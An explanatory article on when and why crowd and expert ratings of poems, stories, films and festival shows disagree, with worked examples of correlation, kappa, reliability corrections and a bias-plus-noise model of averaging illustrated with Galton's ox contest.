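# Crowd and expert judgement on subjective ratings: when and why they disagree

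## Crowds, experts and ways to measure their disagreement

People rate films, poems, wines, gadgets and designs to award prizes, advise buyers, choose what to fund or study creativity. Most raters have no training in what they judge, and trained raters are scarce and expensive. Researchers have therefore compared the two groups many times, largely to find out whether many ordinary raters can replace a few specialists. The results range from close agreement to almost none, partly because agreement differs between kinds of product and kinds of rater. They also vary because "disagree" has several meanings, so two groups can disagree completely in one sense while agreeing perfectly in another.

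Critics and audiences disagreed widely, for example, about *Michael*, a film about the singer Michael Jackson that opened in April 2026. After its first weekend, TheWrap's *Reel to Real* reported a critics' score of 33% and an audience score of 97% on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews. WCCB Charlotte's *‘Michael’ moonwalks to $97 million opening, shattering record for music biopics* reported a critics' score of 38%. With either critics' score, the gap was roughly 60 points.

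The two Rotten Tomatoes percentages are shares of positive ratings, not average marks. One is the share of professional reviews that are positive, and the other is the share of users who give a film at least 3.5 stars out of five. A film that every user rates 3.5 stars therefore scores 100%, while one that half of users rate five stars and the other half three scores only 50%, despite its higher average of 4.0. Critics gave *Michael* a lukewarm average of 4.9 out of 10, so the gap in average marks was probably smaller than the gap in percentages.

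A gap in average marks has several possible explanations. Critics may mark every film lower than audiences do but rank the films in the same order, or they may rank them differently. Telling these possibilities apart requires marks for several films. The two groups are also selected differently. Critics often see a film because an editor assigns it, as Singer (2026) points out in *2026 Movies With the Biggest Difference in Rotten Tomatoes Scores*, whereas the audience for *Michael* had chosen to buy a ticket. The groups may also have judged different things. Welsh (2012), in *Expertise and the Wisdom of Crowds*, suggests that professional reviewers may be rating artistic merit while amateurs rate their own enjoyment. A critic who marks *Michael* as a biography and a fan who marks it as an evening out could agree on every fact about the film and still give it different marks.

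### Who does the rating

A *crowd panel* is a group of non-experts, often paid online workers, who independently rate items that a researcher assigns to them. An *expert panel* is smaller, usually three to ten people with training or professional standing in the kind of product they rate. Creativity researchers have a standard procedure for such panels, the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Its judges work alone, receive no scoring guide and rely on their own sense of what is more or less creative.

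*Quasi-experts* fall between the two groups, with more experience than the public but no professional standing. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, give an example from art: if an expert is someone whose work hangs in galleries and museums, a quasi-expert might be a master's student in fine art. Keen amateur film reviewers are also quasi-experts.

*Self-selected reviewers* choose both what to try and whether to rate it. They supply most of the star ratings on the internet. Their ratings differ from a crowd panel's even when their tastes are the same, because people tend to pay for things they expect to like. Singer argues that many people who post film ratings are also invested in a film's success and want a high score to prove it. His argument is a columnist's interpretation of 15 films he picked for their large gaps, so it shows how selection could affect ratings but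 not by how much.

"Expert" is the hardest of these words to define. One approach relies on credentials and reputation, another on performance. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against relying on reputation or quality of reasoning alone, since an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently even if the reasoning has no link to results. But measuring performance requires correct answers, and there is no correct rating for a poem. Lee (2012) describes an alternative from the psychologists Shanteau and Weiss, who require an expert to tell different items apart and to do so consistently. Researchers can check both without knowing the right answers, but an astrologer might also meet both requirements.

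Credentials also qualify people to judge only a narrow range of work. Kaufman and Baer note that a Pulitzer Prize poetry jury would not be ideal for judging the poems of nine-year-olds, and that a specialist in haiku may be a poor judge of sonnets. For car commercials, they list advertisers, car makers, network executives, film-makers and prospective buyers as possible judges, and it is not obvious whose judgement should count. Rotten Tomatoes uses an approval rule. Under its *Tomatometer Criteria*, a review counts if the site has approved either the critic or the publication. Qualified judges may also disagree with one another. In a study of children's musical compositions that Kaufman and Baer recount, three composers disagreed so much that the researcher could not use their ratings, while music teachers agreed well with one another.

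### Fact, taste and the yardstick

The statistician Francis Galton studied guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair, where scales could settle who was closest. In an example from IESE, a Spanish business school, how much a film will earn also has an objective answer, but how much one person will enjoy it does not. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) defines matters of taste as those with no universal, objective truth.

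Many rating forms mix questions of fact with questions of taste. In a story retold by the philosopher David Hume, two wine tasters detect a leather thong and an iron key at the bottom of a barrel. Whether the wine carries a trace of leather is a question of fact, but this doesn't settle whether the wine is good. Hume noted that people say there is no disputing about taste, yet dismiss anyone who ranks a minor poet with Milton.

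In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz asked 241 Americans whether they had ever said or thought that one person had better taste than another, and 93% had. When those people were asked what good taste meant, a quarter said, in effect, that it meant liking what they themselves like. About 15% said it meant preferences that most people share or that have stood the test of time, and 8.5% said it was all relative. If a survey asks only whether a design is "good", its results will mix judgements based on all of these meanings.

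Linguists speak of "faultless disagreement" when two people contradict each other and neither is wrong. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) found that people's judgements of when this happens depend on the wording of the dispute, who is talking and the judge's own attitude to the subject. So the border between fact and taste is partly a matter of opinion, and a researcher who wants to call one group more accurate has to say what will count as the right answer.

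| Yardstick | What counts as right | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | The average of a specialist panel | Specialists agree, and quality in a field is what its specialists recognise |
| Overall average | The mean or median of all raters | Everyone answered the same question, and individual errors cancel |
| Sales | What people paid for | Purchases follow quality more than advertising, price or fame |
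| Test results | Measurements such as battery life or sharpness | The measured properties are the ones that matter to users |
| Later influence | What other makers go on to imitate | Influential work was better, and not just better known |
| Later enjoyment | The rating a person gives after trying the item | People report their own enjoyment accurately |

The choice of yardstick can decide the result in advance. Kaufman and Baer measure creativity by expert consensus and hold that where experts and non-experts differ, the experts' opinion should prevail. A study that follows this rule can show that a crowd matches the experts or falls short of them, but never that it did better. Kaufman and Baer argue that agreement alone proves little, because non-experts might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium, and that would measure its appeal to them. This is a fair point against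 treating popularity as quality, but it does not show that experts' shared preferences are free of fashion, and they accept that a field's standards change over time. They also accept that the right judges depend on the purpose. They would use the Academy Awards to predict which films will shape later film-making and the People's Choice Awards to predict box-office takings.

When judgements are tested against later enjoyment, each person has their own right answer. Analytis and colleagues used ratings of 100 jokes by some 14,000 people and treated each person's own ratings as the truth to predict. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, Johannes Müller-Trede and colleagues did something similar with music and short films, and found that consulting other people's judgements could improve predictions of one's own enjoyment. A crowd can therefore be a good guide for someone with mainstream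 tastes and a bad one for someone with unusual tastes.

### Offset, correlation and agreement

Suppose an expert panel scores five items out of ten, and two different crowds score the same items. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Experts | Lenient crowd | Unrelated crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| E | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| **Average** | **4** | **7** | **4** |
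| Offset from experts | – | 3 | 0 |
| Correlation with experts | – | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs in the experts' order | – | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The *offset* is one group's average score over all items minus the other's. Although the lenient crowd has an offset of three points, it ranks the items in the same order as the experts, and subtracting three from each of its scores gives the experts' scores. The unrelated crowd has no offset, but its scores don't help predict which items the experts prefer.

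*Correlation* captures that difference. It measures how closely two groups' scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step):

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two groups' scores for an item, and x̄ and ȳ are the groups' averages. Because the formula uses only differences from each group's own average, a constant offset between the groups doesn't change the result. For the unrelated crowd, the five products in the numerator are 2, −2, 0, −2 and 2, which sum to zero.

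A correlation of 0.5 means little to most readers. The *share of pairs ranked the same way* is easier to picture. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the share is the percentage of them in which both groups prefer the same item. Guessing gives 50%. When both sets of scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, a correlation of r gives a share of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians, so a correlation of 0.5 means agreement on two pairs in three and a correlation of 0.9 means agreement on about 86%. The share counts a near-tie as much as a pair whose scores are far apart.

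*Kappa* suits verdicts such as "recommend" or "reject". It compares the observed rate of agreement, p₀, with the rate that chance alone would produce, pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If two critics each recommend 80 films out of 100, they will agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so agreement on 84 gives a kappa of only 0.5. Kappa is also sensitive to offsets between the groups' scores. If a score of 5 or more counts as a recommendation in the table above, the experts recommend two items and the lenient crowd recommends all five. They agree on two out of five, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero even though their scores are perfectly correlated. Percentages of positive reviews have the same weakness because they also depend on where each group's scores fall relative to a cut-off.

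In practice, crowds and experts usually differ both in their average ratings (an offset) and in how they rank items. Welsh found 191 shows at an arts festival in Adelaide that both professionals and amateurs had reviewed. The professionals averaged 3.59 stars and the amateurs 4.33, an offset of about three-quarters of a star, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.32. Subtracting the offset from every amateur rating would make the averages equal but leave this weak correlation unchanged.

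### Reliability and the size of the panel

A weak correlation between groups can also come from noise within them. *Random error* is the part of a score that is peculiar to one rater: a bad mood, a private association, a slip of the finger. *Reliability* is how far a second panel of the same kind and size would reproduce the first panel's averages. Researchers most often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha:

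α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the raters' variances) / (variance of the total scores)]

Here k is the number of raters, and variance measures how widely scores spread across the items. If the raters' scores are unrelated, their highs and lows tend to cancel, so the variance of the totals is about equal to the sum of the separate variances and alpha is near 0. If three raters give identical scores, the variance of the totals is nine times that of one rater's scores, while the sum of the separate variances is only three times as large, and alpha is 1. A rater who scores every item higher by the same amount does not lower alpha, because adding a constant doesn't change any of the variances.

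Alpha rises with the number of raters, so a figure without a panel size is hard to interpret. The Spearman-Brown formula makes the dependence explicit. If a single rater's scores have reliability r₁, the average of k such raters has reliability

R = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

Kaufman and Baer describe a study in which 106 novices rated poems. Ratings from random groups of ten had an average reliability of 0.58, which implies about 0.12 for one novice. From this, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.94 for all 106, and the researchers observed the same value.

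Researchers can use the formula to plan panel sizes. Raters with an individual reliability of 0.12 need a panel of about 66 to reach 0.90, while raters at 0.40 need 14. This assumes that the added raters are of the same kind as the existing ones and that raters do not influence one another. Kaufman and Baer stress that high reliability does not show whether a panel is measuring the right thing. Raters who all misread the question in the same way, for example, can still produce highly reliable ratings.

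Noise in either panel pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Charles Spearman's correction for unreliability estimates what the correlation would be if both panels were large enough for random error to vanish:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2)

If two panels have reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, the square root of their product is 0.72. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.36 by 0.72 corrects it for noise and gives 0.50. The remaining gap between 0.50 and 1 is not due to noise, so hiring more raters of the same kinds will not remove it. If the observed correlation were 0.65, the corrected one would be 0.90, and most of the apparent disagreement would be noise that larger panels could average out.

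The corrected correlation describes hypothetical, noise-free panels, so the observed correlation is more useful for choosing between two actual panels. The correction can also produce impossible values above 1 when the reliability estimates are too low, and it does not account for a narrow range of quality among the items. When nearly all the items are fairly good, even raters with similar standards will give ratings that correlate weakly. Welsh suspected this problem in Adelaide, where few poor shows attracted reviews from both groups. Self-selected reviewers add another difficulty because different people rate each item. In Welsh's data, 529 of the 731 amateurs reviewed only one show, so it is impossible to tell whether a five-star rating from one of them reflects the show or a habit of giving everything five stars.

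## How large the gap is for poems, stories, films and stage shows

The usual measure of creativity in psychology requires expert judges, but psychologists would often rather recruit students, so they have had both groups rate the same poems and stories under controlled conditions. The evidence on films and stage shows comes mostly from published ratings by critics and audiences. These are ratings of real products, but researchers don't control who rates what.

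### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Before Amabile set out this technique in 1982, many researchers measured creativity with paper-and-pencil tests, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, object that the scoring often reflected the test-maker's own idea of what is creative. People's scores also rose when testers told them that creative answers would count. Amabile instead asked people to make something, such as a collage or a poem, and had judges rate the results. Jeffries (2012) recounts in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that Amabile argued no objective criterion for creativity existed and perhaps never would. Her working definition therefore counts a product as creative if suitable judges, working separately, agree that it is.

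Judges work alone, without a scoring guide, and compare the products only with one another. A student's collage would score near the bottom if judges compared it with a professional artist's. Each judge sees the products in a different random order, because a shared order could make judges agree for reasons unrelated to the products. When researchers try a new task, they also ask judges to rate technical skill and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, to check that the creativity ratings don't just measure how well made a product is or how much the judges like it. If the panel's reliability reaches about 0.70, researchers average the creativity ratings and treat the result as the product's creativity.

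The originators have relaxed their view of who may judge. Hennessey and colleagues ask that judges know a field well enough to have formed their own standards, and they report that even children rate paper collages reliably. For physics or computer programming, they would want a much narrower set of judges. Kaufman and Baer give experts the final say and accept students as stand-ins only if their ratings closely match the experts'.

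### Short poems

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) compared how experts and students rated poems in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. They asked 205 students at two American universities to spend about ten minutes writing a "SciFaiku", a science-fiction poem of three lines and fewer than 17 syllables. Ten published poets, whom the researchers found through a website for former members of a poetry workshop, then rated the poems. So did 106 other students, who took part for course credit. The researchers told raters to read the poems twice, first sorting them into low, medium and high, then scoring them from 1 to 6.

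The poets' average score was 3.09 and the students' was 4.47. The correlation between the two panels was only 0.216, which means they put about 57% of pairs of poems in the same order.

Random error explains little of this gap. The poets' ratings had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.832 and the students' had 0.935, so the correction for unreliability gives

corrected r = 0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935) ≈ 0.245

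Even with an unlimited supply of poets and students, the two groups would agree on only about 58% of pairs. A panel of ten students would have had a reliability of 0.575, but averaging 106 students' ratings removed most of the noise. The students therefore had a stable collective opinion about which poems were creative, and it had little in common with the poets' opinion.

Kaufman and Baer later described the 0.575 as the average for random groups of ten students, but the original researchers calculated it from the full panel's 0.935 with the Spearman-Brown formula, so it isn't independent evidence that the formula works. The original researchers also reported that the poets' reliability fell to 0.804 when adjusted to ten raters, although there were only ten poets. Using 0.804 in the correction gives 0.249, so this oddity doesn't affect the conclusion.

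The 1.38-point offset is less reliable than the correlation. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the poets had higher standards because they usually read better poems. But raters were told to place roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, so anyone who complied would have an average near 3.5. The paper also lists 6.88 as the students' highest average score for a poem, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 6.

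The students and poets may have used different scales. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer, Cropley and Reiter-Palmon, 2013) describes a companion set of stories that raters scored from 1 to 10. If the students also scored the poems from 1 to 10 while the poets used 1 to 6, the students' 4.47 would be about 2.9 on the poets' scale, and the offset would nearly disappear. This is a guess, and a mistake in the data could also explain the 6.88. A simple difference in scale would not change the correlation or either reliability.

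### Short stories

The companion study, *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009), found a much smaller gap. Students had ten minutes to write a story titled "2305" or "Execution". The writers and student raters were apparently the same people as in the poem study, since their numbers, ages and sexes are identical. The ten experts were all published writers with experience of reading student work, and eight had advanced degrees in creative writing or English.

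The students rated the stories slightly higher than the experts did, with an average of 4.79 against 4.50. The correlation between the two panels' ratings was 0.709, which corresponds to the panels ordering about 75% of story pairs the same way. Both panels had a reliability of about 0.92, and correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.77.

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. With about 200 items in each, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.34 for poems and 0.63 to 0.77 for stories. Noisier ratings of poems don't explain it either, because a single student's ratings had a reliability of about 0.12 for poems and 0.10 for stories, estimated from the full panel. Students agreed with one another about equally weakly on both, but their shared opinion resembled the experts' only for stories.

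Kaufman and colleagues think the gap may be larger for poems than for stories because people are less familiar with poetry. Novels fill the best-seller lists, while few people read poems. An earlier study that Kaufman and Baer describe fits this explanation. High-school students with a talent for writing rated 28 poems and 27 stories, and they agreed with experts about as closely on poems (a correlation of 0.78) as on stories (0.77). Similarly, in a study of paintings, experts and novices tended to agree about figurative works but not about abstract ones.

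In one of Amabile's early studies, five poets and five well-educated non-poets rated cinquains, a simple five-line form, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.80. If this result is sound, familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Kaufman and Baer discount it because practising poets rarely write cinquains, so it is unclear who would be an expert in them. Their objection is reasonable, but it also applies to science-fiction haiku, because publishing poetry does not make someone a specialist in that form.

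The material itself may also matter. A three-line poem gives raters little to go on, whereas anyone can see whether a story is finished and has a plot. Consistent with this, the experts also agreed more about the stories. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of about 0.55 for stories and 0.33 for poems. The fiction writers also all knew student work, while the poets qualified by having published. Because the two studies differ in the form of writing, the length of the pieces and the experts' background, they cannot show which of these mattered most.

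Baer and colleagues later gave the same stories to 41 quasi-experts, a mixture of English teachers, trainee teachers and students of creativity research. Their combined ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.89, well above the figure for the 106 ordinary students. The researchers also drew 100 random groups of ten from the ordinary students. These groups' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.56 on average, but individual groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.76, so a study with only one such group could have found a gap as wide as the one for poems.

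### Films

Plucker, Kaufman and colleagues (2009), in *Do experts and novices evaluate movies the same way?*, collected ratings of 680 films from 2001 to 2005 to compare critics, enthusiasts and ordinary viewers. The critics' scores came from Metacritic, which averages professional reviews, and the enthusiasts' came from IMDb and Box Office Mojo, where anyone can register and rate films. The ordinary viewers were college students. Kaufman and Baer put the number of students at 129, while Jarrett (2009), in *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way*, gives 169.

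Critics gave the lowest ratings and students the highest, with site users in between. Students and critics also had the lowest correlation, at 0.43, compared with 0.65 for students and site users and 0.72 for site users and critics. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) describes the students' and critics' ratings as very highly correlated, but at 0.43 the two groups would agree on the order of only about 64% of pairs.

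Plucker and colleagues see the results as a continuum of expertise with blurred boundaries, and the three correlations support that reading. If students and critics had nothing in common beyond what each shared with site users, their correlation would be about 0.47 (0.65 × 0.72). The actual correlation was 0.43. Students who had seen the most films gave lower scores and agreed more with the critics.

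Noise may explain more of the gap for films than it did for poems. Few students can have seen most of the 680 films, so many of their averages probably come from a handful of ratings, while averages on a large public site usually come from many more. Site users may therefore have correlated better with both other groups partly because their averages were less noisy, regardless of their taste.

A later analysis, *Investigating polarisation in critic and audience review scores*, suggests that the divide persists. It covers 225 films released from 2002 to 2016 and reports that two sets of critics' scores correlated more strongly with each other than with audience scores. This is partly because the two sets came from Rotten Tomatoes and Metacritic, which collect many of the same reviews.

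Other research has measured popular taste by ticket sales, which can exaggerate the disagreement. Marketing campaigns and heavily promoted opening weekends can inflate box-office takings, as Live Science points out in *Study: Ordinary People Have Good Taste, Too*. When Holbrook and Addis allowed for the effects of marketing, they found that ordinary viewers and film experts tended to agree.

### Stage shows at the Adelaide Fringe

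Any act can register for the Adelaide Fringe, an arts festival that had about 750 shows in 2011. Welsh compared 365 star ratings by 54 professional reviewers with 1,436 ratings by 731 amateurs on a public website. Over all reviews, the amateurs averaged 4.33 stars and the professionals 3.55. At least half of the amateur ratings were five stars. The gap was nearly the same for the 191 shows that both groups reviewed. The correlation between the two groups' ratings of those shows was 0.32, which is equivalent to agreeing on which of two shows is better about 60% of the time.

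Reviewers within each group also disagreed. Two professionals who rated the same show differed by 0.56 stars on average, and two amateurs by 0.82. Welsh calculated the amateur figure only from shows with two to four amateur reviews, because the most popular shows would otherwise have dominated the average. One popular show had 60 amateur reviews, 58 of which gave it five stars.

These differences matter because so few critics reviewed each show. Only 70 shows in the data had more than one professional rating, so for at least 121 of the 191 shared shows, the "professional average" is one person's opinion. Welsh doesn't report reliabilities, but if one critic's ratings had a reliability of 0.6 and the amateurs' averages 0.5, correcting for noise would raise the correlation from 0.32 to 0.58. The Adelaide figure shows how well a festival-goer could predict one group's published ratings from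 the other's, but it probably understates how much the groups' tastes overlap.

Amateurs choose which shows they see, which further distorts the comparison by raising their average. Welsh suspects that they also mostly review shows they loved or hated, whereas professionals have to review whatever they see.

People's choice of what to see can also change how shows rank. Suppose that everyone in town would give a comedian four stars. One person in five would give an experimental opera five stars, and the rest would give it two. A crowd panel that had to watch both would average 4.0 for the comedian and 2.6 for the opera. But if only the opera's admirers buy tickets for it, it averages 5.0 and ranks above the comedian. A critic who saw both and agreed entirely with the panel would then seem to disagree with the audience.

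Welsh found that no show with six or more amateur reviews averaged below three stars, and none with 14 or more averaged below four. He concludes that popular shows tend to be better and that following the crowd is a sensible way to choose. This may be right, but averages of many ratings vary less than averages of one or two. With an overall mean of 4.33, very low averages would become rarer as reviews accumulated even if popularity had nothing to do with quality.

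Amateurs who posted more reviews gave lower ratings on average (a correlation of −0.20), and the most prolific were about as strict as the professionals. Experience may have made them more demanding, as with the students who had seen the most films. Another possible explanation is that someone who sees 30 shows at a festival will probably run out of those they were sure to enjoy.

### The figures side by side

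The last column applies the formula for pairs to the uncorrected correlations, so it describes the panels researchers actually used. Where the table gives no corrected figure, the reliabilities needed to calculate it are missing.

| Work rated | Groups compared | Average scores | Correlation | Corrected for noise | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 short poems | 106 students and 10 poets | 4.47 and 3.09 (scale uncertain) | 0.216 | 0.245 | 57% |
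| 203 short stories | 106 students and 10 writers | 4.79 and 4.50 | 0.709 | 0.767 | 75% |
| 680 films | Students and critics | Students higher | 0.43 | – | 64% |
| 680 films | Students and site users | Students higher | 0.65 | – | 73% |
| 680 films | Site users and critics | Site users higher | 0.72 | – | 76% |
| 191 stage shows | Amateur and professional reviewers | 4.33 and 3.59 | 0.32 | – | 60% |

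Noise and self-selection probably explain much of the low correlation in Adelaide. The poem study had two fairly reliable panels and assigned everyone the same poems, so its low correlation is the clearest sign in the table of a real difference in judgement.

### The circularity objection

A difference in judgement does not show which group is right. The Consensual Assessment Technique settles that question by definition. Hennessey and colleagues define validity as agreement among appropriate judges, so a product is highly creative if such judges independently say it is. The objection is that this is circular. Experts might agree because they took similar courses and absorbed the same fashions, and the technique would then measure conformity to those fashions and could not detect the error.

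The poem study shows that agreement among judges is not enough to make a panel a valid measure of creativity. The students agreed with one another more than the poets did, yet the two panels' scores were barely related, so both panels cannot be valid. Validity therefore also depends on who counts as an appropriate judge, which agreement among experts cannot establish. Kaufman and colleagues partly concede this. They write that using experts gives the method "face validity", meaning that it looks reasonable, and accept that experts may apply inappropriate standards or have a biased agenda.

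Defenders of the technique can accept that expert standards come from training. According to Cseh and Jeffries, Amabile thought that people learn a field's standards through education and experience and then use them to judge new work. If "creative" means creative by the current standards of poetry, knowing those standards qualifies someone to judge. This answers the objection, but it means the poem study can show only that the students did not share the poets' standards, not whose favourite poems most readers would enjoy.

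If training fully explained expert agreement, people with different training should agree much less with the experts. We can test this with comparisons Kaufman and Baer report between creative writers, schoolteachers and psychologists who study creativity, which used the same 28 poems and 27 stories that the talented high-school students rated.

| Groups compared | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
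| Psychologists and writers | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Teachers and writers | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Psychologists and teachers | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Training as a writer cannot explain why psychologists agreed so closely with writers about poems. The high-school students had no careers in writing but also came close to the experts, which is further evidence that the agreement isn't purely a professional fashion. But all of these raters were unusually interested in writing, creativity or education, so a wider shared culture could still explain why they agreed.

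The evidence from visual art is less clear. In Amabile's study of collages by 22 girls, artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' ratings but only 0.44 with psychologists'. This fits the objection, but with only 22 collages the difference could easily be due to chance. Dollinger and Shafran showed five people with a background in psychology some drawings with experts' scores. These people then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of five artists. They may have picked up the artists' conventions in one short session, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so they might have agreed with the artists anyway.

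Shared training does not guarantee agreement either. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study of fashion illustrations in which three experts agreed no better than three novices did, and the three composers who judged children's music could not agree at all. Hennessey and colleagues report that teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea all gave reliable ratings, but each group judged work by local children, so the ratings could have been reliable even if each country had a different standard.

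Other studies offer limited help because researchers apply the technique in such different ways. Haiying Long analysed 84 studies that used it and found that their methods varied widely and did not necessarily prove its validity, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*. Answering the objection fully would require a measure that does not come from experts, such as later influence or readers' enjoyment, and the poem study had none.

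## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging 106 students' ratings removed most of their random error for both stories and poems, but it brought the ratings close to the experts' only for stories. This difference comes from what remained in the students' ratings after averaging.

### The parts of a score

Take one rater's score for one item and subtract the group's offset. What remains is a sum of three parts:

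score = yardstick value + shared error + random error

A group's shared error on an item is its typical score minus the yardstick value, and it may be positive for one item and negative for the next. Random error is the difference between an individual rater's score and the group's typical score. Suppose experts would give a photograph 80 out of 100, which serves as the yardstick, and the crowd's typical score is 65. The crowd's shared error is −15, and a crowd member who gives the photograph 72 has a random error of +7.

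Travis M.'s *How (And When) To Learn From Crowds* presents a popular version of this model, in which an estimate consists of signal, individual noise and systematic bias. "Systematic bias" here includes both shared error and the offset.

When we average the scores of n raters, the yardstick value and the shared error pass into the average unchanged, because they are the same for every rater. The random errors partly cancel. If the raters work independently and each random error has variance v, the sum of the n errors has variance nv. Dividing that sum by n divides its variance by n², so the random error in the average has variance v/n.

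The panel's average therefore misses the yardstick by the shared error, b, plus a leftover random error, e. The square of that miss is b² + 2be + e². The middle term is zero on average, because e is as often positive as negative in its effect, and the average of e² is v/n. Over all items, this gives

expected squared error = s² + v/n

where s² is the average of the squared shared errors, so s is their typical size in points on the rating scale.

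Only the second term depends on the number of raters. With v = 4 and s = 0.5, the expected squared error is 4.25 for one rater, 0.65 for ten, 0.29 for a hundred and 0.254 for a thousand. Going from one rater to ten removes most of the error, and beyond a hundred almost all of the remaining error is shared by the raters.

### Galton's ox

The best-known success of averaging is the ox-weighing contest that Galton (1907) described in *Vox Populi*. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards and discarded 13 that were defective or illegible. He reported that the median of the other 787 guesses was 1,207 lb, 0.8% above the true weight of 1,198 lb.

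Both of Galton's numbers were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the middle guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The middle guess, which Galton used as the crowd's estimate, was therefore 11 lb too high, while the mean of all the guesses was exactly right at 1,197 lb. The old figures still appear, for example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026).

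The individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If they were independent, averaging 787 of them would shrink the random error to about 62/√787, or 2.2 lb. The mean matched the correct weight exactly partly by luck, since it could easily have missed by two or three pounds. The choice between mean and median mattered more. More than half the entrants (434) guessed too high, which put the median above the correct weight, but the low guesses included more extreme ones, which pulled the mean down to it.

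With only one ox, we also cannot distinguish an offset from shared error. A crowd might overestimate every animal's weight by the same amount, or overestimate fat animals and underestimate lean ones, and only a contest with several animals would show which.

Galton's crowd may have been mostly experts. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most people who entered such contests were butchers, farmers and others who estimated the meat on live cattle as part of their business, and that many of them compared notes after a contest and corrected their later guesses. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that the wildest guesses were too far off for experts, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this. If Perry-Coste was right, the contest shows how well a very large expert panel can do when its members regularly correct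 their estimates against a scale, which people who rate poems can't do.

### The crossover point

The model also gives the size at which a crowd overtakes an expert panel. Let a crowd of n people have shared error s_c and random variance v_c, and let m experts have s_e and v_e. The crowd has the smaller expected squared error when

s_c² + v_c/n < s_e² + v_e/m

Solving for n gives

n > v_c / (s_e² + v_e/m − s_c²)

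provided that the expression in brackets is positive. If it is zero or negative, the crowd's shared error alone is at least as large as the experts' total error, and no number of extra raters will help.

Suppose experts have a random variance of 1 and no shared error, while crowd members have a random variance of 4. The average of three experts' ratings then has an expected squared error of 1/3. A crowd with no shared error matches this when 4/n = 1/3, which takes 12 people. If the crowd has a shared error of 0.5, its square contributes 0.25, which leaves 0.083 for random error, so the crowd needs 48 people. At a shared error of 0.6, the square is 0.36, which is already more than 1/3, so no crowd is large enough. A crowd can match the three experts only if its shared error is below √(1/3), or about 0.58.

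The same calculation for other panel sizes gives the smallest crowd that does at least as well as the experts:

| Number of experts | Their squared error | Crowd needed if s = 0 | If s = 0.5 | If s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 8 | 16 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 12 | 48 | No number |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16 | No number | No number |
| 10 | 0.10 | 40 | No number | No number |

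Without shared error, matching a panel of experts always takes four crowd members per expert. Shared error raises that number as the panel grows. A crowd of six can match one expert even when no crowd of the same kind, however large, can match four, so a result about single experts is weak evidence about panels.

So far we have assumed that the experts have no shared error. This is true by definition if expert consensus is the yardstick, but not otherwise. If the three experts had a shared error of 0.5, their expected squared error would be 0.583, and 18 crowd members with a shared error of s = 0.6 would match them. If the experts' shared error were 0.6 and the crowd's were 0.5, 37 crowd members would outperform any number of experts.

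### Why copying acts like shared error

The term v/n assumes that raters make their random errors independently. Someone who sees that a film already averages 4.5 stars, and raises their own score to fit, repeats the early raters' errors instead of adding an independent one. If the random errors of any two raters have a correlation of c, the variance of the panel's average is no longer v/n but

c × v + (1 − c) × v/n

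The first part doesn't shrink as n grows, so it has the same effect as s². For the crowd in the example, where v = 4, a correlation of just 0.09 adds a permanent 0.36 to the squared error, as much as a shared error of 0.6 would. With that correlation, no crowd, however large, could match the three experts.

Under this formula, a group of raters whose errors have correlation c is worth at most 1/c independent raters, however large the group. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

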